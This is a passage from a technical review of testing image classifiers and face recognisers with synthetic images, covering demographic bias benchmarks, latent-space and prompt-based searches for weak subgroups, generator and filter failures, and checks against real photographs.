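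The false match rate also depends on how the tester forms the pairs. Suppose a recogniser falsely matches 1 in 1,000 pairs from the same group and 1 in 10,000 pairs from different groups. In a test set with ten groups of equal size, a tenth of random pairs come from the same group, so the overall rate is about 1 in 5,300. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) found that a set of generated faces chosen only to have the right share of each group gave a false match rate that was too low.

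### Building 600 synthetic people

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the matched-face method to recognition. They generated faces with EG3D, a GAN that models the head in three dimensions, so they could set the viewing angle directly instead of searching for a latent direction that turns the head.

The researchers sampled 100,000 faces, labelled the race and gender of each with a public classifier, and fitted linear boundaries to find the attribute directions. From each random starting face, or seed, they made six versions, one male and one female for each of three races (White, Black and East Asian). A human annotator reviewed 1,000 seeds and kept 300 whose six versions looked realistic and matched the intended groups. A program then chose 100 of these by repeatedly adding the seed whose face shape differed most from those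 already chosen. This gave 600 base faces, 100 for each group.

Liang and colleagues then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each base face. They turned the head 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and used a relighting network to light the face from above, below, left and right. They used latent directions to make the face younger or older, and to change its expression from a frown to a broad smile. This gave 16 altered images and the original for each of the 600 people, or 10,200 in total. They painted everything except the head white, partly because some images had artefacts such as stray fingers.

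They paired each base face with its own altered versions and with versions of three other people of the same race and gender. They report 12,000 same-person pairs and 36,000 different-person pairs. But sixteen altered images for each of 600 people would give only 9,600 same-person pairs. The reported number fits if each series also included the unaltered face, in which case 2,400 pairs compare an image with itself. No recogniser fails on those pairs, so they would lower every group's false non-match rate by about a fifth without changing the order of the groups.

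### Nine opinions on each pair

Liang and colleagues used human ratings instead of the intended labels. Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" (0) to "likely different" (1). The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. They counted the pair as the same person if this average was 0.3 or less.

Suppose the nine ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle five average 0.25, so the label is "same person". The average of all nine is 0.33, which would make the label "different people". Trimming reduces the influence of careless raters, but it discards the views of a minority who may have noticed a real difference.

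The 48,000 pairs required 432,000 ratings from 1,905 people. Ratings of the same pair varied widely, with a median standard deviation of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random answers would give 0.35. Liang and colleagues cite the 0.3 figure as evidence that the ratings were consistent. In the earlier study of single faces, the standard deviation was near 0.1 for most attributes. An average of nine ratings with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.1, so many pairs near the cut-off could have received either label. Moving the cut-off to 0.2 or 0.4 did not change the overall pattern of results.

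Raters also scored how fake each image looked, and the researchers removed those that looked most fake, leaving 11,682 intended same-person pairs and 35,406 intended different-person pairs. The removed images included men with hairstyles more typical of women. Some real men have such hairstyles, so removing these images made the test slightly less representative.

### Results for three research models

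The target models were three public recognisers, each trained on a different large collection of photographs (VGGFace2, MS1MV3 or Glint360K). All three made the fewest errors on White men and women. The other differences depended on what had changed between the two images:

| Change | Differences between groups |
| --- | --- |
| Pose | Clear differences by race in all three models; the Glint360K model did markedly worse on Black women |
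| Light | Mostly small, but the MS1MV3 model did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three models did best on White men |
| Age | All three models did worst on Black men; the VGGFace2 model did much better on White faces |

Differences between men and women were less consistent. Pairs from different demographic groups received the lowest similarity scores, which supports the decision to test only pairs of the same race and gender.

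Changes in pose and expression affected the models more than changes in age and lighting. This ranking applies only to the ranges tested, because a 30-degree turn and moderately strong lighting cannot be measured on the same scale. Much harsher lighting might have affected the models more than the turn did.

The study's 48,000 pairs reuse faces, so they are not all independent. For each group and each kind of change, it has 1,500 different-person pairs, drawn from at most 300 combinations of two people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, only one or two of these pairs would be falsely matched, and they might show the same two lookalikes. The results can be used to detect large differences at fairly high error rates, but not to tell whether a recogniser falsely matches 1 in 16,000 pairs, the rate in one of the NIST figures.

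### Whether the method could create the differences

The attribute directions came from another classifier's labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues had mostly avoided such labels because the classifier could be biased. If it tended to label short-haired Black women as men, for example, the direction that makes a face female would also lengthen the hair, and the test would contain few short-haired Black women. Human ratings of skin tone and gender agreed well with the intended groups, which shows that the faces look like members of their group but not that they represent the variety within it.

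If the synthetic faces within a group varied too little, that group's false match rate would rise. The best evidence against this explanation is that raters' similarity judgements did not differ significantly between groups for either kind of pair.

But that evidence depends on the raters being equally good with all faces, and people generally recognise members of their own group better. Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. If most were more used to White faces, they may have seen the Black and East Asian faces as more alike than they were. Black and East Asian faces with the same ratings as White ones would then be more distinct, and the test would understate the models' difficulty with them. Rater mistakes can also count against a recogniser. If raters mistake two Black women for one person and the recogniser correctly tells them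 apart, the test records a false non-match.

Liang and colleagues note that the best face recognition programs outperform expert face analysts, so on difficult pairs the raters may be less reliable than the program they are checking. They suggest asking the same questions about photographs of real people. Because the true identities would be known, this could show how often raters are wrong about each group.

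The small effect of age may also be partly due to the human labels. When ageing changed a face so much that raters no longer saw the same person, the pair moved from the same-person set to the different-person set, and a recogniser that rejected it was counted as correct. The same-person set therefore excludes the age changes most likely to cause a false non-match.

Raters may also have matched the hair instead of the face, because images made from the same seed often have nearly identical hairstyles. The researchers removed the hair with a segmentation program and obtained similar trends.

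The three racial categories leave out many people, including South Asians, for whom Geradts found some of the highest false match rates.

### Synthetic sets made for evaluation

Human ratings are expensive, and other test sets rely on the labels their images were meant to have. Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, kept their synthetic people distinct by using a face recogniser to reject any new StyleGAN2 face whose embedding was too close to that of an earlier one. The recogniser was poor at telling children apart, so this rule removed most of the children. Filtering a test set this way can remove the people whom recognisers confuse.

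The synthetic set Syn-Multi-PIE imitates the Multi-PIE studio photographs, so the two can be compared directly. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, when the lighting differed within a same-person pair, four neural networks rejected 5% to 11% of the pairs of photographs and 8% to 12% of the synthetic pairs. When the expression differed, three of the networks rejected 14% to 16% of the pairs of photographs but 44% to 50% of the synthetic pairs. The expression edits may have altered the faces' identity, but they cannot have destroyed it in most cases, because the fourth network, ArcFace, still accepted 75% of the synthetic pairs.

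Text-to-image models made it easier to request balanced groups of synthetic faces. Nzalasse, Raj and colleagues (*SIG*, 2024) describe a pipeline that defines each person by blending three names in a prompt. Its 3,975 names per racial group allow more than ten billion combinations within each group. They used it to make ControlFace10k, a set of 3,336 synthetic people balanced over four racial groups, two genders and three ages, each shown from the front, left and right.

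Different names did not produce sufficiently different faces in ControlFace10k. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) measured an average similarity of 0.667 for same-person pairs and 0.624 for different-person pairs in *Beyond Real Faces*. At the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal, both were 41%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. In Vec2Face, a synthetic set made for training, the average similarities were 0.458 and 0.007, and the equal error rate was 0.9%.

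This weakness also limits what ControlFace10k can show about groups. Nzalasse and colleagues report similarity scores by race but no error rates. ArcFace gave its highest scores to pairs of different Indian faces, while another recogniser, GhostFaceNet, gave its highest to pairs of different African faces. Both were tested on the same images, so this difference must come from the recognisers. Both recognisers' scores showed the Asian faces to be about as distinct as real ones. The recognisers may handle these faces well, or the generator may have made them more varied. Nzalasse and colleagues suspect bias in both the recognisers and the generator, but they cannot separate the two with their data.

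Synthetic sets designed for evaluation have not proved better for testing than those designed for training. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared model rankings in 2026, the rankings on Syn-Multi-PIE had an average correlation of only 0.03 with those on real test sets, although the 2025 review had judged it the most promising evaluation set. MorphFace and Vec2Face, both designed for training, gave the rankings that agreed best with real data.

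Error rates by group are available from Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025), in *GANDiff-FR*. They generated 200 people in each of five groups and used a diffusion model to change pose, light or expression. At one threshold for everybody, with an overall false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the false non-match rates were, in percent:

| Recogniser | White | Black | East Asian | South Asian | Hispanic |
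| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| CosFace | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| AdaFace | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

All three did best on White faces and worst on South Asian faces. Reaj and colleagues attribute 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression, whereas Liang and colleagues found that lighting mattered less than pose and expression. Reaj and colleagues' newer result deserves less weight because their paper gives the largest gaps between groups as 6.3, 3.8 and 2.5 percentage points, while its table implies 4.4, 2.5 and 1.3. The paper also describes no human check that the altered images still show the same person.

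### Pairs of expressions in pain detection

Some pain detectors also work on pairs, comparing a face with a neutral picture of the same person so that wrinkles are less likely to be mistaken for a grimace. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPain*, tested such a detector on 5,355 synthetic people from five ethnic groups. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random pain image higher than a random image without pain, so guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.729 on young faces and 0.663 on old ones, 0.749 on women and 0.670 on men, and 0.623 on older East Asian faces.

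Taati and colleagues interpret these differences as biases of the detector, but another of their experiments suggests the age gap has a different source. They trained the same kind of detector from scratch on the synthetic images, which included many older faces. It scored 0.755 on young faces and 0.692 on old ones, almost the same gap as before. Pain may be harder to see in the generated older faces, or this type of detector may handle older faces poorly whatever its training data. The gap between men and women nearly disappeared in the new detector, so the original detector's training is a more likely cause of that gap.

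The synthetic women also looked more alike than the men, which would inflate the women's false match rate in a recognition test. Among East Asian women, 5.7% of pairs of different people had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.3% among White men. The prompts used nine nationalities for East Asian faces and 43 for White faces, which may explain part of the difference.

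## Finding weak subgroups that nobody named in advance

Liang and colleagues compared six groups of people under four kinds of change, all of which they had chosen beforehand. If their recognisers had also failed on people in headscarves, the results would not have shown it. Searches have the same limit. The rules that Ul Haq and colleagues learned for facial points involve only pose and head model, because the program varied only those settings.

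A longer list of attributes helps only if somebody thinks of the right one, and few testers would have listed empty plates for an object classifier. Some researchers have therefore taken attributes from a generative model's latent space, and others have searched over written descriptions.

### Optimising a direction in latent space

To test hair length, Balakrishnan and colleagues started with the attribute and looked for its direction in latent space. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, first looked for a direction that changes the classifier's output, then asked people what attribute it represented.

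The program starts with an arbitrary direction $w$. It samples a latent vector $z$, moves it along $w$ in steps $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$, generates an image at each step and runs the classifier on all of them. If $p_i$ is the classifier's output for the $i$-th image, the loss is

$$L_V = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |p_{i+1} - p_i|\right).$$

Suppose the probability of "man" along one direction is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The average change from one value to the next is 0.1, and the loss is 2.3. Along another direction, the average change is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ to lower the loss, which favours directions like the first. The method needs gradients from both the generator and the classifier, so developers can use it on their own models but not on a cloud service.

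The direction that changes a gender classifier's output most is probably the one that turns men into women, and a tester would learn nothing new from finding it. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty when $w$ overlaps with the direction of the target attribute or of any attribute the tester already knows about.

The program was set to avoid age, glasses, pose and smiling, and was run on two gender classifiers. It found one direction that changed the lighting and another that made men bald and shortened women's hair. For object and scene classifiers, it found that the score for "tower" depended on whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the score for "bedroom" on the number of beds.

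The directions are less accurate than these examples suggest. In tests on simple images with planted biases, the direction found had an average cosine similarity with the correct one of 0.23 on one dataset and 0.17 on another. This is no better than chance, since a random direction in the ten-dimensional latent space would average about 0.26. On faces, with 512 dimensions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.17, above the 0.04 expected by chance but still nearly perpendicular to the reference direction.

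StyleGAN2 generates each face from a list of style coordinates, many of which control a single visible feature. *Explaining in Style* (2021) tests these coordinates one at a time instead of optimising a new direction. Its method, StylEx, raises and lowers each coordinate on a set of images and keeps the one that changes the classifier's output most on average. It then sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

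An ordinary GAN may never generate the detail that a classifier depends on, so StylEx trains its own GAN and penalises it when the classifier's output for a regenerated image differs from its output for the original. On retinal scans, changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classification of every scan with this training and of none without it, because the ordinary GAN generated only healthy retinas. For a gender classifier, the training made almost no difference (83.2% of classifications reversed, against 82.7% without it). For cats and dogs, changing ten coordinates reversed only 25% of classifications.

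A reversed answer can be correct. If changing a coordinate deepens the wrinkles on a face, a classifier of apparent age should change its answer. Even for that classifier's strongest coordinate, which added or removed glasses, it is unclear whether a reversal is an error, since people may look older with glasses.

### Naming what changed

A direction is a list of numbers, so somebody has to describe what it changes. In the user study for *Explaining in Style*, people watched the effect of changing a coordinate and described the most prominent difference in one to four words. For the strongest age coordinate, everybody wrote "glasses". For all but one of the coordinates, every description had a word in common, which suggests that most of them control something people can recognise.

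Li and Xu's results were less consistent. Ten people named the most noticeable change in each series of images or answered "cannot tell". In one of four tests on faces, 68% of the answers were baldness or hair length. In another, the most common answer was age, which the program was supposed to avoid, followed by skin tone at 36%.

Asking people only for the most noticeable change also hides other changes. The direction they labeled "lighting" also altered beards, and the classifier may have responded to the beards even though people noticed the light. The label is therefore a hypothesis that the tester still has to check on new images.

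The search also can't find an attribute that the generator never learned to draw, such as a headscarf.

### Covering combinations of words

A search over text avoids the naming problem because it describes each subgroup in words from the start. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called PromptAttack, which finds weak combinations of attributes that nobody had thought to test. Experts choose the attributes and their values, so the method can't find an attribute outside their list.

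The experts write a template such as "{view} view of a {colour} minivan in front of a {weather} {background}". With three values for each of the four attributes, the template gives $3^4 = 81$ prompts. Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, covers every pair of values instead of every combination. Four attributes form six pairs, each with nine combinations of values, which makes 54 combinations to cover. One prompt covers six of them, so at least nine prompts are necessary. These nine are enough:

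| View | Colour | Weather | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front | White | Sunny | City |
| Front | Red | Rainy | Beach |
| Front | Orange | Snowy | Forest |
| Side | White | Rainy | Forest |
| Side | Red | Snowy | City |
| Side | Orange | Sunny | Beach |
| Rear | White | Snowy | Beach |
| Rear | Red | Sunny | Forest |
| Rear | Orange | Rainy | City |

At 16 images per prompt, the test takes 144 images instead of 1,296. But no row includes an orange minivan from behind in the snow, so the test would miss a failure that occurs only when those three values are combined. Covering every triple of values takes 27 prompts, or 432 images.

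The reduction in testing is greater for larger templates. Metzen and colleagues used five attributes for minivans, which gave 18,720 subgroups, and covered every combination of three attribute values by testing 1,230 of them. A failure that depends on three values will therefore appear in at least one prompt, but one that needs a particular value of all five attributes has only about a 1 in 15 chance of being tested.

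The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 16 images for each prompt. The loss on an image is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the intended class, and the program ranks the prompts by median loss. The median keeps a few images of the wrong object from dominating the ranking. But it can also hide a real weakness, because a classifier that fails on a quarter of a subgroup's images and is confidently right on the rest has a median loss near zero.

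Metzen and colleagues first checked that naming attributes in the prompt improves coverage of subgroups. They defined 100 subgroups of cars by colour, background and type, and generated 40,000 images with and without these attributes in the prompt. With the plain prompt "An image of a car", at least one subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompt included the attributes, every subgroup made up at least 0.5%, compared with the 1% each would have in an equal split.

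In a second test, they rigged a classifier of cars and trucks to fail on one combination of colour, background and car type, and repeated this for 20 combinations. With 16 images per prompt, PromptAttack ranked the rigged subgroup at or near the top of the 100 subgroups, even when the generator took only five steps and produced visibly poor images. The method can therefore recover a weakness that the template describes, but the test doesn't measure how often real weaknesses fall outside the template.

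### Minivans, snowploughs and people

The search found that five ImageNet classifiers often labelled a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, as a "snowplow". VGG-16 made this mistake on 25% of the images. A vision transformer, a newer kind of network, made it on 300 of 1,000 images, although changing any one attribute alone did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are orange and in snow more often than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the lack of a plough. The larger samples matter because the worst of 1,230 prompts would look bad partly by chance.

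Another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, mistook only 1% of the same images for snowploughs, which Metzen and colleagues take as indirect evidence that the images show minivans. They also found 16 matching photographs on the web. Each classifier mistook six to eight of these for snowploughs, and ConvNeXt-B mistook six. The photographs therefore support the finding that this subgroup is difficult, but a test of ConvNeXt-B on the generated images alone would have found almost no errors.

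A second template described people by age, gender, region, hair and background, and the search covered 1,371 of 12,150 subgroups. In some subgroups, including old African men with long hair, one classifier labelled up to 25% of the images as apes. An average over all African men or all old men could have hidden this. As with the minivans, measuring how common the error is in practice would require photographs.

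### Starting from failures or from photographs

Other methods let a model choose more of the attributes, or keep the generated images closer to real photographs. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes the classifier's failures in words. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs by changing their captions. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) teaches the generator what each class looks like in the classifier's training data.

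| Method | Starting image | Source of the label | Source of the attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiles and colleagues | Generated from the class name | The prompt | Captions of misclassified images |
| Prabhu and colleagues | An ImageNet photograph | The photograph's label | A language model's change to the caption |
| Vendrow and colleagues | None; generated from a word learned from photographs | The learned word | The tester |

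Wiles and colleagues generate images of a class, keep those the classifier gets wrong and have a captioning model describe them. They then use each caption as a prompt to generate new images. If the classifier fails more often on these than on images from the original prompt, the caption describes a weak subgroup. They also test each sentence of the caption separately to find the one that matters.

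The sentence "it is on a flower" came from the captions of images of flies that a ResNet-50 had mistaken for bees. Adding it to the prompt made that mistake 497 times as common, and adding "it is in a net" made the classifier call a crayfish a chain-link fence 3,721 times as often. These multiples are large because the starting rates were tiny. The share of flies mistaken for bees rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%, and the total error on flies rose from 0.48% to 4.11%. Measuring the 0.0014% rate took 1.4 million images.

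Images from another generator, DALL-E 2, showed the same pattern. The classifier labeled none of 30 images of flies as bees, but it labeled nine of 30 images of flies on flowers as bees. On photographs from a web search, the number labeled as bees rose from none to two in 30, and the number labeled as chain-link fences rose from none to four in 30. Neither difference is statistically significant with so few photographs.

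The photographs were also much harder overall. The classifier failed on 8% of flies in ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 0.48% of generated ones. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces typical, conservative examples. For Persian cats, their search found that a green background raised the error to 0.64%, but it missed a worse subgroup, cats walking in snow, which had an error of 8.15%.

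Starting from a photograph gives more realistic images and a label that somebody has already checked. Prabhu and colleagues caption each photograph, use a language model to change one thing in the caption, and use a diffusion model to edit the photograph to match. A filter rejects caption changes that are too close in meaning to the labelled class. On photographs from 15 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.86% to 74.01% after the edits. Replacing huskies with schnauzers made one dog sled harder to recognise, but changes of background had the largest effect.

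To check that the drop did not come from the diffusion model, Prabhu and colleagues had it reproduce the original photographs without edits. Accuracy on these was again 79.86%. This control doesn't test whether the edits kept the right class in the picture. Fifteen people looked at a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If the other 5% are wrong labels and the classifier would have been right on about 80% of those images, they account for roughly 4 of the 5.9 points lost. The sample is small, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

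### Plates on the grass

Images generated from a prompt can differ from ImageNet photos in the object as well as the scene. Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion drew empty plates whether or not the prompt mentioned grass. The classifier may therefore have failed because the food was missing rather than because of the grass.

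To avoid such mismatches, they use textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the generator from example images. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the word, not the generator's weights, until prompts containing the word reproduce the examples well. They learned one word for each ImageNet class. On images generated with the learned word for "plate", accuracy was 90% without grass, 75% with grass and 6% when the plate was empty. They then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and found that emptiness was the problem.

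The first experiment had found a real weakness but misidentified its cause. Adding plates on lawns to the training data might not have fixed it unless those plates also happened to be empty. The learned word has a drawback too, since it reproduces what is typical in the training photographs and makes unusual versions of the object less likely unless the tester asks for them.

### When the picture does not match the prompt

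Text-to-image models sometimes draw the wrong object. Wiles and colleagues put the rate at 1.45% for unambiguous prompts, which is higher than the classifier's total error on their plain images of flies. Ambiguous words, such as "walking stick" (a cane or an insect), and prompts with several objects cause further mistakes. One prompt for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced the lemon without the salt shaker. Such omissions are a particular problem for findings like the crayfish in a net, because if the generator drew only the net, a classifier that answers "fence" may be nearly right.

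More often, the generator leaves out or alters a detail. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes and Goldblum (2025) tested five models for 27 kinds of mistake, such as the wrong number of objects or the wrong colours. *FailureAtlas* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that these mistakes are linked to scarce training data. A generator may therefore be least reliable on the rare subgroups that most need testing. If it draws an ordinary minivan instead of an orange one in the snow, the classifier will pass without being tested on the rare case.

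Newer models still have this tendency. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests whether they can draw scenes that defy expectations, and its instructions to the automatic grader include a warning that all models often draw normal objects instead.

The generator may also add details from stereotypes. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the edit altered the person's apparent gender and made the body muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered apparent race, and "stylish" sometimes added make-up. A test of occupation built from these images would partly be a test of gender and race. Prabhu and colleagues checked all their edited images and removed eight for such reasons.

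Generators can also produce a rare attribute too often. Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate that about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9% of the generated crayfish they examined were blue. A search that starts from random generated images will put too much effort into blue crayfish and too little into whatever the generator rarely produces.

### Filtering with a second model

Nobody can inspect a million images, so testers use a second model to remove bad ones. Vendrow and colleagues use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. They keep an image meant to show a dog on a beach only if it matches both "a photo of a dog" and a caption for the beach well enough. In their user study, people found the requested object and setting more often in the filtered images than in the unfiltered ones.

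The filter kept 92.6% of the images from the plain prompt, but only 73.2% of those in snow, 48.3% of those in rain and 29.9% of those that were supposed to include a person. For some difficult settings, it left no images of certain classes, so the test could not cover those classes in those settings.

Some of the discarded images were probably valid. Vendrow and colleagues set the class threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of real ImageNet photographs, so the filter would reject about a fifth of those photographs too. A low score may mean that the object is missing, but it may also mean that the object is small, half hidden or obscured by fog, and a classifier is likely to fail on images like these.

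Suppose a generator produces 100 valid images of a subgroup. The classifier is wrong on 10 of the 20 most difficult images and 4 of the other 80, so its error is 14%. If CLIP also has difficulty with those 20 images and the filter removes them, the measured error falls to 5%. The error could be underestimated even more when the target model is itself built on CLIP, because the filter and the target would fail on many of the same images.

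A filter can instead check which parts of the image the edit changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) has one model outline the region that should change, then accepts an edited image only if enough pixels changed inside the outline and few changed outside it. This catches an unrequested beard without penalising fog. The check suits local edits such as adding a hat, but is less well suited to replacing the background, which is meant to change most of the picture.

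People are still the most reliable check, and their time is best spent on the images the classifier got wrong, because wrong labels are more common there. *DILLEMA* (2025) edited ImageNet photographs and found that only one of 300 randomly chosen results had lost its original label. Of 100 results that a classifier had got wrong, people could still classify most correctly. In driving scenes, the edits kept the pedestrian in 84.6% of cases, but that figure comes from only 13 usable answers. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* also lets its human judges answer "unsure", which separates ambiguous images from mislabelled ones.

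Captions also need checking, since *Symbal* (2026) shows that captioning models make recurring mistakes linked to particular visual features. In the method of Wiles and colleagues, an invented detail does limited harm, because new images made from a false caption should not raise the error rate. A detail that the captioning model always leaves out is a bigger problem, because the search will never test it.

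### Agents and vision-language models

Recent systems use a language model to run the whole search. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to test it, and revises its hypothesis based on the scores. Because the agent proposes the attributes itself, no person has to supply a list or name a direction.

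Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes two sets of prompts for the same object, one with the attribute and one without it. If the target model's average scores on the two sets of images are too close, the agent starts again. In one run, it first concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. That conclusion failed the check, and the agent then found that images of bears in direct contact with a child scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

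Among existing models, the agent found that CLIP's image encoder used classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the detector YOLOv8 used crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding suggests that pedestrians away from crosswalks are a subgroup worth testing. But the agent compares scores, not miss rates. Its two sets of prompts also don't hold the rest of the scene fixed, so streets without crosswalks may differ in traffic or in how far away people stand. Removing the crosswalk from the same picture would be a cleaner test.

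Vision-language models can fail because of the image, the question or the combination of the two. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) separates these causes on eight models by altering the image's latent code, the wording of the question, or both. It attributes a failure to the combination only if neither change causes it alone, and this rule rejected 22.5% of the candidates. An automatic judge decides whether a failure is genuine, and human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures the judge confirmed.

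*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) instead trains a program to ask questions that a model answers wrongly. The program found 126 failures, against 109 for the best alternative, and covered 11 skills that no alternative had tested. It searches over questions rather than generated images, so it would find a weakness in counting more easily than one on orange vans.

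Image editors now follow plain-language instructions, which makes the approach of Prabhu and colleagues much simpler. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to help build pairs of pictures that differ in one visible fact, to test whether a model's answers depend on the picture or on associations learned in training. Editing is also cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 4,396 successful edits out of 5,079 attempts with Qwen-Image-3.0, which took 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan, or roughly 2 US cents per successful edit. At that price, the 19,680 images of the minivan test would cost about $400.

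Image generators still have trouble drawing unusual content. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to draw animals with the wrong number of legs and similar oddities, and had to reject many of the results. Some were ambiguous or poor pictures, and the pattern of rejections is consistent with Gemini tending to draw familiar attributes. The paper also used Gemini to redraw the ordinary pictures without changing their content, so that both sets contain its artefacts. If a model then fails only on the odd animals, the artefacts are less likely to be the cause.

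## Checks against planted weaknesses, physical objects and real faces

A weakness found on generated images is a prediction that the model will also do poorly on similar photographs, and it can be tested in several ways. The easiest check is to plant a known weakness in a model and see whether generated images reveal it. A harder one is to photograph real objects in the positions where a simulator predicts errors. The most demanding check is to compare performance gaps between groups of synthetic people with those between groups of real people.

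### Networks trained without one side of the face

Before searching for unknown failures, Ruiz and colleagues tested whether their rendered faces could reveal a weakness they had planted. They took CASIA-WebFace, a set of about 491,000 web photographs, and estimated the yaw of every head by fitting a 3D head model to the photograph. On their yaw scale, −1 and 1 are the two full profiles. They trained one face recogniser without photographs below −0.5, where the head turns more than about 45 degrees to one side, a second without those above 0.5, and a third on all the photographs. Each filter removed about a tenth of the photographs.

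They then rendered 25 synthetic people, each from the front and at every yaw angle. Both images in a pair show the same person, so a good network should return a high cosine similarity throughout. Plotting the average similarity against yaw gives one curve per network. The area between a damaged network's curve and the normal network's curve measures the damage:

| Photographs removed | Yaw −1 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1 |
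| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Positive side | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Tests on the rendered faces correctly identified which side was missing from each network's training data. At the full negative profile, the network trained without that side scored 0.18 below the normal network, while the one trained without the other side scored only 0.01 below the normal network.

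The first network's accuracy also fell considerably on the side included in its training data (4.68). Faces are nearly symmetrical, so training on the missing photographs might have improved its accuracy on both profiles. A tester who saw only this network's results could have concluded that its training data lacked profiles from both sides.

In the earlier experiments of Kortylewski and colleagues, most of the training images were renderings too. Here the gap was in real training photographs, and testing with renderings still revealed it. But Ruiz and colleagues did not run the damaged networks on real profile photographs, so the experiment confirms where the weakness lies but not how large it is. A loss of similarity also doesn't always cause an error. With a threshold of 0.3, the recogniser still accepts a pair whose similarity drops from 0.70 to 0.52, but rejects one whose similarity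 drops from 0.40 to 0.22.

Ruiz and colleagues chose pose because it is the easiest attribute to carry over from rendered faces to real ones. A given turn of the head is the same in a renderer as in reality, and yaw is a single number. Skin tone and age are harder to carry over. Ageing changes the face's shape, folds, hair and skin texture together, and a face model that smooths out wrinkles may render an "older" face that a recogniser handles easily. The experiment therefore leaves open whether rendered faces would reveal that a network had been trained without people over 60 or without dark-skinned people. Repeating the test with photographs of those groups removed from the training data would answer the question.

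A planted gap in hair colour gave a less clear result. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) used a GAN to alter faces until a gender classifier changed its answer. With the full training data, the alterations tended to turn women's hair black and men's hair blond. The researchers then retrained the classifier without any photographs of blonde women. In their example of a man's face, the probability of "male" fell sharply even in versions without blond hair, and blond hair still appeared later in the series. This was unexpected, because a classifier that had never seen a blonde woman should treat blond hair as a sign of a man. For the example woman, hair colour seemed to matter less than before. It would be hard to guess from these two faces which photographs were missing.

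### Renderings recreated in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether the results they had found on renderings for ResNet-18, the classifier that had struggled with mugs, also held for photographs of real objects. They used a studio room for which they had a matching 3D model, and objects that they had both physically and as meshes. Some of the objects came from a standard collection for robotics research, and they bought and scanned the others. For each object, they picked five renderings that the classifier had labelled correctly and five that it had got wrong. For each rendering, they placed the real object by hand, used a phone app to match the rendering more closely, and took a photograph.

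The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. If the renderer had no predictive value, agreement would have been about 50%, since half the renderings were failures by design. Agreement was higher for objects made of simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more careful surface textures might raise agreement.

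An agreement of 85% is good for individual predictions but can still distort error rates. Suppose that 85% of simulated failures are real failures and 85% of simulated successes are real successes. If a classifier fails on 10% of the renderings in one subgroup, its real error there is

$$0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 22\%.$$

In a subgroup where the classifier fails on 30% of the renderings, the real error is 36%. The subgroups stay in the same order, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. The overall 85% agreement could also hide different rates, such as 95% for predicted successes and 75% for predicted failures.

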